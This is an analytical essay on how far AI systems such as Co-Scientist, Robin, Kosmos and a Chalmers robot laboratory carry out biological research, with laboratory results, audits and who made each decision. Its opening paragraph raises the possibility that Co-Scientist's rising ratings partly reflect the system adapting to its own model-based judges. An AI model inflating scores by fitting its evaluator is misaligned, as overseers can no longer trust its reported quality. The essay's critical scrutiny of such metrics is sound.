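Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses from 203 research goals into ten groups by when the system produced them. They found that later groups had higher ratings, with no sign of levelling off, and took this as evidence that quality improves with more computing. But some of the rise could come from the system adapting to how its hypotheses are judged. The agents that write later hypotheses have the system's own criticisms of earlier ones in their prompts, and the same family of models judges the matches that determine the ratings.

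Human judgments are a better check, but there are few of them. Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult research goals, and for 11 of these they ranked the outputs of four AI systems without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best. The lead is narrow, since the average across four systems must be 2.5. The experts also gave its ideas the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Their preferences appeared to match the order of the Elo ratings, although Gottweis and colleagues caution that studies this small do not support reliable conclusions.

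Tests on questions with known answers measured the probability that the system's reviews would score a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 would be guessing. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 0.629 without the Meta-review agent's feedback and 0.634 with it. On a dataset the team built, it rose from 0.521 to 0.597 with the feedback. The reviews therefore give some indication of whether an answer is correct, but they are far too unreliable to replace an experiment.

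### Drugs for leukaemia

In the first laboratory case, researchers used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. They limited the system to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or about 78,000 possible pairs. For the leukaemia experiments, they gave oncologists the 30 top-ranked candidates, and the oncologists chose five. Laboratory staff then applied each drug to leukaemia cells in dishes and measured how much it reduced the cells' growth.

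Three of the five drugs worked: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. A drug's IC₅₀ is the concentration that halves cell growth, so a lower value means a stronger drug. Binimetinib's IC₅₀ was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, and much higher in a control line of non-leukaemia cells.

An earlier clinical trial had already tested binimetinib for this disease and found that it did little on its own for heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had a mutation in the RAS genes. Co-Scientist instead proposed the drug for patients who had not yet had treatment. In a later analysis, it recommended binimetinib for frail, heavily treated patients, because the drug avoids a common interaction with antifungal medicines. Tests on cells in a dish can't show which suggestion is right, if either is.

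A second round asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. The paper describes this as a test of what the system could propose without oversight, and the system did produce the list without expert feedback. But experts again reviewed it and picked three drugs for testing. Two of them, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect. The third, KIRA6, gave these results:

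| Cells | IC₅₀ of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells, which suggests that a dose could kill one type of leukaemia cell and spare healthy ones. The results for the other lines are much less encouraging, because KIRA6 was hardly more potent against NOMO-1 than against the controls, and it harmed the controls at lower doses than it took to harm HL-60 or MOLM-13. The system had rated the idea as only moderately novel, since other researchers working on this leukaemia had already studied the protein that KIRA6 blocks.

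In a third round, the team tested seven drug combinations on two cell lines. In MOLM-13, the drugs mostly had a larger effect together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a, this was true of some combinations, but in others the drugs worked against each other.

These experiments show that Co-Scientist can find active compounds in a large set. But the team tested only the system's candidates, so the results don't show whether three out of five is a high success rate. That would require a comparison with drugs the oncologists chose without the system, or with drugs drawn at random from the list.

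### Targets for liver fibrosis

The liver study included such a comparison, though a very small one. Liver fibrosis is scarring that builds up after long-term damage. Researchers at Stanford University asked Co-Scientist which epigenetic changes (changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence) might be worth targeting, and which drugs could do it. Experts selected three of the top-ranked hypotheses. The laboratory tested drugs for those three targets on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown from cells, and observed them with live imaging. Drugs for two of the targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One was vorinostat, which US regulators have already approved to treat a type of cancer.

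In a New Scientist article that Fanatical Futurist reposted in *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025), Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said there was "nothing new here" because all the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. Gary Peltz, who led the Stanford work, pointed out that he had also picked two drugs that had more published evidence behind them, and neither had worked.

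Peltz's reply addresses a different objection from O'Reilly's. It suggests that the system chose well among known options, which would be useful even if none of them were new. But only five drugs were tested, and if two of them were going to work regardless of who picked them, a random split would put both among the system's three 30% of the time. Peltz also said that Google had given him a small amount of money to cover the tests.

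### How a genetic element spreads between bacteria

The third case concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. Some bacterial chromosomes contain stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI has the genes to build its own head but no tail, so it must take a tail from a phage. A team at Imperial College London, led by José Penadés and Tiago Costa, had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in seven species, even though relying on phage tails should confine them to a narrow range of hosts.

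He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) report the team's answer in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*. Infected cells burst and release tailless heads containing the cf-PICI's DNA. Outside the cell, these heads attach to loose tails from phages that infect other species. To test this, the researchers mixed tailless heads from *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with tails from phages that grow in *E. coli*. The hybrids could carry the DNA into different species, depending on the tail.

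Co-Scientist could not have read this result because the team had held back publication while a patent was pending, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). The researchers had not planned to use the result as a test. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Costa explains that he first asked the system about conjugation, in which bacteria pass DNA directly to each other. It returned five hypotheses, but checking even the best one would have taken months, so Penadés suggested asking a question that they had already answered.

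The team gave Co-Scientist some background and asked how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. Costa told the BBC that this was "a mirror of the experimental results" that had taken the team several years to obtain. Penadés was also impressed, but in the interview he was more specific about what was missing. He said the system got the final picture right and identified the two proteins, the adaptor and the connector, that determine which tails a head can use, but it did not explain how the process happens and its output lacked many of the new concepts in the team's paper.

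Critics objected that earlier papers already pointed to the answer. In 2023 the team had published a paper on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails, and had given it to Co-Scientist as background. New Scientist concluded that the system had received everything it needed and had not come up with an entirely new idea. The team's own account strengthens this objection. The team says it began with the hypothesis that the heads might attach to tails from phages other than the one that had activated the cf-PICI, which is close to what Co-Scientist proposed. Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the laboratory's several years is therefore misleading, since much of the laboratory's work went into finding out whether the idea was true and how it worked.

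The researchers mainly reply that the published work lacked the final step. In 2023 they thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Penadés says they had assumed for years that whatever a burst cell releases must already be a complete, infective particle. The system may have succeeded because it did not rely on that assumption.

*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked Co-Scientist against other language models. According to *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a post in the microbial ecologist's newsletter thinkmicrobe, seven other AI systems, including OpenAI's deep research and DeepSeek-R1, received the same information and none suggested an interaction between heads and tails. This is good evidence that the answer did not simply follow from the background papers. It doesn't show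 which part of Co-Scientist made the difference, because Co-Scientist ran for days and the others for minutes.

According to the newsletter, the outputs also read more like research directions than hypotheses. If so, the match is less impressive, because "Look at whether the heads interact with different tails" is easier to get right than a full account of release, assembly and infection. And since the researchers knew the answer, they could have unintentionally chosen background material that led towards it. The other suggestions don't have that problem. Penadés has said that the remaining four top hypotheses all made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and is now working on it. A positive result would be stronger evidence of discovery than the match was.

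### A public tool and a link to laboratory equipment

In May 2026 Google announced that it would offer Co-Scientist to individual researchers as a tool called Hypothesis Generation, starting with people who had registered their interest. Google's help page, *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*, describes an interview in which an agent asks the user to define the problem, the criteria for success, the areas to explore and any preferred methods. The user then chooses a standard run or a more thorough advanced one, either of which may take several hours. The resulting report ranks the proposals by Elo rating and sorts them into "High Potential" and "Non-Viable". Google advises users to "frame your requests as precisely as possible". The user is expected to supply the initial question, which the tool can help refine.

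In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) later linked Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that grows materials from hot gases. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, and the reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to them. Co-Scientist could use results from equipment like this to revise its hypotheses in a closed loop, which Gottweis and colleagues had described as a future possibility.

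### Who made the five decisions

People chose the area and the question in all three biomedical cases. For leukaemia, an expert wrote the prompt in less than an hour. Co-Scientist then had wide freedom within the question to choose which drugs, targets or mechanisms to propose, and it suggested ways to test them. But experts chose which candidates went to the laboratory, and people ran the experiments. This selection took about three hours for leukaemia, and the other two cases needed similar amounts of expert time. In the bacterial case, the main test required no selection because the team had already done the experiments.

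The Supervisor agent ended each run when it judged that the system had done enough. People decided which findings deserved more work, such as the untested idea that Penadés's team took up, and what to publish.

Co-Scientist influenced the direction of research most through its ranking. The oncologists saw only the 30 drugs the system ranked highest, so no other candidate could reach the laboratory.

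## How much of biological research do Robin, Kosmos and robot laboratories run themselves?

Robin, the FutureHouse system published in *Nature* alongside Co-Scientist, covers more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist does. After people run an experiment, Robin analyses the results and uses them to propose the next one. Its successor, Kosmos, works for hours on a single dataset without a laboratory. A third system, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, uses robots for most of its laboratory work.

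### Robin and a drug for macular degeneration

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that do most of the system's work. Crow writes short summaries of the scientific literature, Falcon writes longer reports, and Finch analyses experimental data by writing and running code. At first the system could call them in any order, but it almost always used the same one, so the developers replaced this step with a fixed sequence.

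Robin starts a run from the name of a disease, and the team chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test for drugs that act on it. A model judge compared the proposals in pairs. The winning proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the light-sensing cells of the eye. This layer swallows and digests the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, and Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase it. After reviewing about 400 papers, Robin suggested 30 existing drugs, which the judge also ranked.

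The judge follows instructions that another language model wrote from the choices experts made when comparing some of Robin's drug proposals in pairs. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 if ten drugs were picked at random from the 30. The judge was also more consistent than the experts. When shown the same pair again, it picked the same drug 88% of the time, while the experts did so 61% of the time.

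The laboratory work then went through three steps:

1. People tested the top-ranked drugs on a standard line of retinal cells. They gave the cells each drug for an hour, added particles that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Finch found that a drug called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Y-27632 blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton.
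2. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug switches on or off. People repeated the experiment and sequenced the cells' RNA. Finch ran eight separate analyses and looked for genes on which most of them agreed. The activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from the cell, had tripled.
3. Robin used the first results to propose more drugs, and people tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

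The number of drugs in the first step is unclear. Ghareeb and colleagues name five candidates, one of them a pair of drugs. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's account (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives ten. The compound list in the methods has 21 entries, which would fit ten candidates in each round.

The size of ripasudil's effect is also uncertain. Finch calculated that the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analyst got 1.75-fold from the same data. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two analyses as similar, except that the human also removed a faint background signal. That step doesn't explain the gap, because subtracting the same background from both groups would make the ratio larger. Ripasudil is also hard to compare with Y-27632 because the cells received it at five times the concentration (100 micromolar against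 20). Ghareeb and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need more doses, but they treat the result as a sign that Robin improves its hypotheses from one round to the next. The data support the weaker conclusion that a second ROCK blocker also worked.

Linking the disease to ROCK was a short step. One paper in Robin's literature search had already reported that the ROCK blocker Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in cells from human donors, and researchers had suggested ROCK blockers for other diseases of the retina. Robin's contribution was to connect these findings to dry macular degeneration. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the developers conceded that this was not a "move-37" moment, meaning a bold leap that people would not have made. Robin's more original suggestion may be KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells'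 daily rhythm. In a 2026 update, Rodriques and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before. They also report tests in cells taken more directly from human tissue. Nature Asia notes that any of these treatments would still have to pass preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### What people decided at the bench

Rodriques and colleagues overstate the AI's role when they write that people carried out the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". Robin had suggested feeding the cells pieces of real light-sensing cells, but people used the glowing particles instead because they had them available. This changed what the experiment measured, since a drug could help a cell swallow a particle without helping it clear the debris that builds up in an eye. People also told Finch what kind of analysis to run and did the first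 stage of processing the RNA data. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch depends heavily on instructions from experts.

Robin's experimental plans are outlines that a laboratory can't follow as written. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) lists the details needed to test an idea on real instruments, including samples, reagents, device actions, quality checks and rules for revising the plan. Scientists filled in these details for Robin. They also decided when to stop, because the cycle continues until a person is satisfied with a drug candidate.

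### How Kosmos keeps track of a long run

FutureHouse's commercial spin-out, Edison Scientific, launched Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, such as explaining why some brain cells are more vulnerable to ageing than others. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report that the system then works in cycles. In each cycle, it runs up to ten literature-search and data-analysis tasks in parallel. It adds summaries of the results to a shared world model, a structured record of the run's findings so far, which it uses to choose the next tasks.

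Kosmos keeps a record of its findings because language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This record lets it work for up to 12 hours without losing track of earlier results. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. When it judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports that link every statement to the paper or code that supports it.

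Nobody can steer Kosmos during a run, but people strongly influence the direction of its research. It cannot fetch public data itself, and it handles datasets only up to about 5 gigabytes. Mitchener and colleagues found that its direction depends on how the scientist words the objective. In preliminary runs for three of their seven case studies, it also depended on how people had prepared the data.

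### The audit of 102 statements

To check Kosmos's accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports it considered representative. Expert scientists tried to confirm each statement through their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos cited. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the total.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
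|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The last figure is imprecise because it is based on only 19 interpretations. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

Interpretations, which combine results with the literature to explain what the results mean, matter most for choosing a direction. A wrong interpretation can lead a system to spend its next ten tasks looking for something that isn't there, while an error in a literature statement may affect only that sentence. If a line of work depended on three interpretations in a row, each with an independent 57.9% chance of being right, all three would be right only about 19% of the time. At the data-analysis rate of 85.5%, the figure would be about 63%. In practice the steps aren't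 independent, and a later analysis may expose an earlier mistake.

The audit also didn't cover whether Kosmos had picked analyses worth doing, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that its interpretations suffer because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, a matter of "scientific taste" that they say further training might improve. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) warn customers in *Kosmos*, the company's announcement of the system, that it often goes down "rabbit holes".

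### Seven discoveries, of which three were reproductions

Mitchener and colleagues present seven findings from runs with academic collaborators:

| Subject | What Kosmos concluded | Relation to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled mouse brains | Cells save energy by recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Reproduced a finding that was then unpublished |
| Perovskite solar cells | Humidity while the film is heated matters most for efficiency | Reproduced a recent finding and added a link between solvent vapour and current |
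| Nerve-cell wiring in five species | Numbers of connections follow a log-normal distribution | Reproduced a finding that its language models may have met in training |
| Scarring of heart muscle | Higher levels of a protein called SOD2 may reduce it | Added support for an existing finding |
| Type 2 diabetes | A protective genetic variant may act through the gene SSR1 | Added support and proposed a mechanism |
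| Alzheimer's disease | Proteins that surround neurons decline after the protein tau starts to build up | Applied a known statistical method in a new way |
| Ageing mouse brains | Vulnerable neurons lose enzymes that keep an "eat me" signal hidden | New |

The reproductions show that Kosmos can do competent analysis without having seen the answer. In the brain-cooling study, its estimates for the 15 most important molecules were almost identical to the human team's. Both used the same data, so the match confirms the calculation more than the biology. Kosmos then tried to rule out a rival explanation, that the cells were making new building blocks, but it could not do so with measurements from a single moment. For the study of nerve-cell wiring, the Kosmos team repeated the run using language models trained before the original work appeared and got the same main findings.

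The diabetes result rests partly on weak statistics. Kosmos devised its own formula for ranking genetic variants, and high-ranking variants did have more experimental support. But to link the top variant to a regulator called ATF3, it compared five genes with several databases and looked for any of 12 regulators. One match reached p = 0.042, but it covered only two of the genes, and a search that broad can easily produce a match like this by chance.

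The last finding is the best example of Kosmos changing direction in response to evidence. Kosmos started with Atp10a, a gene that was more active in vulnerable neurons than in resistant ones. The gene's activity fell with age, so Kosmos checked whether related genes made up for the loss. They did not, and nine of them declined too. These genes produce flippases, enzymes that keep a certain fat molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. If the molecule reaches the outside, it signals immune cells to eat the neuron. Kosmos proposed that this was happening and found that genes for engulfing cells had become more active in the immune cells.

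The human researchers who collected the data had not identified this mechanism. They found a similar but weaker pattern in another group's mouse data and a comparable trend in tissue from people with Alzheimer's disease. Gene activity alone can't show that the signal reaches the outside of the neurons or that immune cells respond to it. Laboratory tests of the idea were still under way when Edison announced it.

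These seven cases don't show how often a run succeeds. Edison's staff often run Kosmos several times on one objective, and separate runs may reach different conclusions. People then have to identify the valuable ones. Mitchener and colleagues describe this as slow work that requires considerable expertise.

### Was the SOD2 finding new?

Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation to study scarring in the heart. People inherit genetic variants more or less at random, so variants that raise the level of a protein act somewhat like a natural experiment. If people with those variants also have less scarring, the protein may be protective, provided that the variants don't affect the heart in some other way. The protein SOD2 was the strongest candidate.

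The developers' accounts differ on how new the SOD2 result is. Rodriques and Hinks list it among four "novel contributions to the scientific literature". Mitchener and colleagues give the same count in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they put SOD2 in a section on additional support for existing findings.

The second description fits better. Earlier studies had connected SOD2 with scarring in mice, and another group had reported a correlation between the protein and scarring in people. Kosmos added evidence that the relation in people may be causal, but the discovery was not Kosmos's alone. The scientists had told it which statistical packages to use, following an analysis they had recently developed, and their own unpublished version also ranked SOD2 first. The two analyses agreed on 31 of the 32 proteins that each identified.

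Kosmos went beyond its instructions by suggesting how SOD2 levels might be controlled. It proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small regulatory RNA attaches. This is the most original part of the analysis but also the least secure, because current databases don't predict such a site at that location.

A similar argument broke out in September 2026 over a claim by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, 950 of Anthropic's agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern before, but Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that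 the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denies having learned from those conversations. Other biologists objected that finding an odd pattern is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. The same objection applies to much of what Kosmos produces, which is a set of candidates for someone else to test.

### Six months of work in a day

Edison claims that one run of Kosmos does the equivalent of six months' research. The figure comes from a poll of seven scientists, who supplied objectives, received the results of a 20-cycle run, and estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months. Rodriques and Hinks call such estimates "intrinsically suspect" and offer two checks.

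One check uses the three reproduced findings, which each took the original researchers about four months. Rodriques and Hinks point out that it's unclear how much of that time the researchers spent on the finding itself. The other check estimates how long a person would take to do the work Kosmos does. Reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each would take 375 hours, and doing 166 analyses at two hours each would take 332 hours. The total of 707 hours is about 4.1 months of full-time work.

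This second calculation measures effort and assumes that a person would have needed to do everything Kosmos did. An experienced scientist might skip most of it. If 150 papers and 30 analyses were enough to reach the same conclusion, the total would drop to about 98 hours, or less than three weeks. The method also counts every unproductive line of inquiry as work, so a system with worse judgment could appear to save more time.

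The estimates also leave out the time needed to check the output. Mitchener and colleagues say a typical run produces three or four narratives with 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in total. At the audited error rate, 15 to 21 of those would be wrong, and nothing marks which ones. The six-month figure is an opinion about seven runs and doesn't measure how much faster those laboratories made progress. Kosmos may still well save months on a suitable problem, especially if an expert can quickly recognise a good result.

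The scientists also judged longer runs to be worth more, and the estimated time roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20. Rodriques and Hinks doubt this would continue because, in their experience, the system is more likely to end up pursuing false correlations in longer runs. They expect the value of a run might eventually fall.

### A robot laboratory for yeast

In September 2026 Chalmers announced a system that both chooses and runs its experiments. It is a new version of Eve, the successor to the robot scientist Adam. King and his colleagues originally built Eve to screen drugs. In the university's press release, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) describes the new version as Eve with language models and automated reasoning added.

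*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) used a search program and a statistical model, not language models, to generate its main hypotheses. The program searched a database of about 60,000 facts about baker's yeast for logical rules, such as "strains that tolerate lithium poorly have this feature in common". The statistical model then linked the rules to amino acid levels inside the cells, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. Most had the same form: a higher or lower level of one amino acid changes how well yeast copes with one kind of stress.

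For each amino acid it investigated, the system picked the hypothesis with the strongest statistical link and chose a control substance. Language-model agents designed the experiment and translated it into instructions for the machines. Robots then grew the yeast, recorded its growth and prepared samples for chemical analysis. People prepared stock solutions, sometimes moved plates and files between machines, and reviewed each proposed experiment for safety.

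The study evaluated nine hypotheses. In this table, "better" and "worse" refer to how well the yeast coped with the stress after receiving the nutrient:

| Nutrient | Stress | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Worse | Worse |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Worse | Worse |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Worse | Better |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Better | Worse |
| Lysine | High sugar | Worse | Better |
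| Arginine | Lithium | Better | No clear effect |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Better | No clear effect |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Better | Better |
| Proline | Formic acid | Worse | No clear effect |

Six of the nine had a clear effect, and three of those six went in the predicted direction, as many as expected by chance. The system was better at finding effects than at predicting their direction, though six cases are too few to judge the method. Some of the failures still revealed interactions that researchers had hardly studied.

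Only the caffeine result fully matched its hypothesis. Arginine built up inside the cells as predicted, made caffeine more harmful, and had a larger effect than the control. In the spermine experiment, glutamate levels inside the cells did not clearly rise, so some other substance may have caused the effect. In the formic acid experiment, the control substance helped the yeast far more than glutamate did.

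The system completed the closed loop once. A statistical model used the formic-acid data to find which substances in the cells were associated with better growth. The system chose aminoadipate because it was the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock. The next experiment confirmed that aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid, which Brunnsåker and colleagues say no one had shown before. However, aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic on their own, which makes the size of the benefit hard to interpret. For the last hypothesis in the table, the system found the relevant data in an earlier experiment, so it did not need a new one.

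Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond setting its scope and limits. Those limits included the organism, the databases, the form of the hypotheses and the kinds of experiment the machines could run. King, the study's senior author, says in the press release that human scientists remain essential for "defining research priorities".

### Slow experiments limit how much a system can learn

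The Chalmers robots tested eight of 1,933 hypotheses in new experiments. Even at one a day, testing them all would take more than five years. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer immediately and at almost no cost. In those fields, a system with poor judgment can still succeed by trying thousands of candidates and keeping the best. In biology, each test is slow and expensive, and may settle only part of the question.

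Because these systems run so few tests, the choice of what to test has more influence on the outcome, and they are weakest at making that choice or depend most on people for it. This weakness is also harder to fix when a study produces only a handful of results, because the system gets little evidence about which of its choices were good. Several of the yeast experiments also left it unclear why an effect had occurred.

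Kosmos avoids the delay of running experiments by working on existing data, which is why it can go through 20 cycles in 12 hours. But this limits it to questions that data collected by others can answer. Some of the mice in its ageing study were 28 months old, and more computing would not have made them age faster. Robots remove some of the human labour but can't make cells grow faster. Fang and colleagues propose closing the loop by having scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses as results come in.

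### Who made the five decisions

| Decision | Robin | Kosmos | Chalmers system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | People chose the disease | People, through the dataset and objective | People chose yeast and the databases |
| Question | The system chose phagocytosis from ten mechanisms it had proposed | People set the objective, and the system formed hypotheses within it | The system chose among 1,933 hypotheses whose form people had fixed |
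| Experiments | The system proposed the tests and ranked the drugs, while people selected from the ranking and changed the method | The system chose the analyses, sometimes with methods that people specified | The system designed them and robots ran most of the work, after a safety review by people |
| Continuing or stopping | People continued until they had a satisfactory drug | The system changed direction and ended each run within a time limit, while people decided on repeat runs and laboratory tests | The system proposed one follow-up, within a scope that people set |
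| Reporting | The system produced the analyses and main figures, and people wrote the paper | The system wrote the reports, and people chose seven findings to present | The system recorded every outcome, including failures, and people wrote the paper |

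## Do experts judge research ideas from language models to be more novel than human ones?

Experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human ones in the first large blind comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). Researchers scored project proposals without being told whether a person or the model had written each one, and the model's proposals averaged 0.8 points higher for novelty on a scale of 1 to 10. The comparison tests only one of the five decisions, the choice of a specific question, because people had already set the topics and nobody ran any experiments. How much the lead means depends on which human ideas the model's are compared with, and on whether reviewers can recognise an old idea in new words.

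### Who wrote and who reviewed

The participants all worked in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one proposal each, and 79 wrote reviews. Twenty-four did both, but never reviewed their own work. The writers were mostly PhD students and had published an average of 12 papers. Nearly all the reviewers had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals before. Writers had ten days and spent an average of five and a half hours. Each received $300, and the five best-scoring proposals earned another $1,000 each.

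Every proposal had to concern prompting, which means improving a language model's answers mainly by changing its instructions. The writers chose among seven topics: social bias, coding, safety, working in many languages, factual accuracy, mathematics, and uncertainty (how well a model can tell when it may be wrong). For each human proposal, the system wrote one on the same topic, because reviewers might otherwise have compared topics instead of ideas.

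The reviewers read 49 proposals of each of these kinds:

- human ideas, which the experts wrote
- AI ideas, which the system itself ranked highest
- reranked AI ideas, which Chenglei Si picked by hand from the system's output

Si's picks and the system's own coincided in only 17 of 49 cases.

Writing style could have revealed whether a person or an AI wrote a proposal, so all proposals followed the same template, from the problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them all in one style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging about 1,190 words compared with about 900 for the human ones.

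Si had predicted that the AI ideas would win, while Yang and Hashimoto had expected no difference. Si's prediction matters a little for the reranked ideas, since Si chose them, but not for the ones the system ranked.

### How the system found its ideas

The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worked on the principle that most ideas are poor, so it should produce a great many and keep the best. For each topic it went through four steps:

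1. The model searched Semantic Scholar for up to 120 papers and scored them for relevance, for whether they reported experiments, and for how likely they were to inspire new projects.
2. It wrote 4,000 short seed ideas. Each prompt contained ten of the best papers, chosen at random, some example ideas, and the titles of all earlier ideas with an instruction not to repeat them.
3. Software turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and dropped any idea whose similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.
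4. The model expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals and compared them in pairs for five rounds. Each round matched proposals with similar numbers of wins.

Only about 200 of the 4,000 seed ideas, or 5%, survived the third step. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, and the total levelled off. So the system could not get more variety just by generating more, even with its earlier titles in front of it. Two hundred ideas were plenty for a study that needed between four and eleven per topic, but a system that had to keep finding new questions in one area for months would mostly repeat itself. (The exact share depends on the 0.8 threshold, and whether models also cover a narrower range than human researchers is a separate question.)

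Si and colleagues tested their ranking model on 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. That accuracy did not carry over to the untested proposals in the study itself, where the model matched the reviewers' verdicts only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The scores

The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea. Si and colleagues analysed the scores in three ways: counting every review separately, averaging the reviews of each idea, and comparing the scores each reviewer gave to AI and human ideas, in case some reviewers were more lenient than others. The last two columns show in how many of these analyses the AI ideas had a statistically significant lead.

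| Average score (1–10) | Human | AI | Reranked AI | AI ahead | Reranked AI ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The lead in novelty is consistent but moderate. Individual scores varied by about 1.8 points around their average. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random review of an AI idea would give a higher novelty score than one of a human idea about 62% of the time.

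On overall quality, the ideas the system chose were no better than the human ones. The ideas Si picked from its output did better, though not in every analysis. The system could produce good ideas but was worse than a person at identifying them.

The reviewers' written comments help explain the pattern. They often found AI proposals vague about how to carry out the method, or objected to the datasets and comparisons. One proposal required further training of a model with 176 billion parameters, which few university groups could afford. Human proposals tended to stay closer to existing work and to problems already widely recognised in the field. Reviewers thought some would probably work but would not be groundbreaking.

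### Did the experts submit their best ideas?

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, close to their median. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) also points out that the AI ideas came from extensive sampling and retrieval, whereas each person contributed a single idea.

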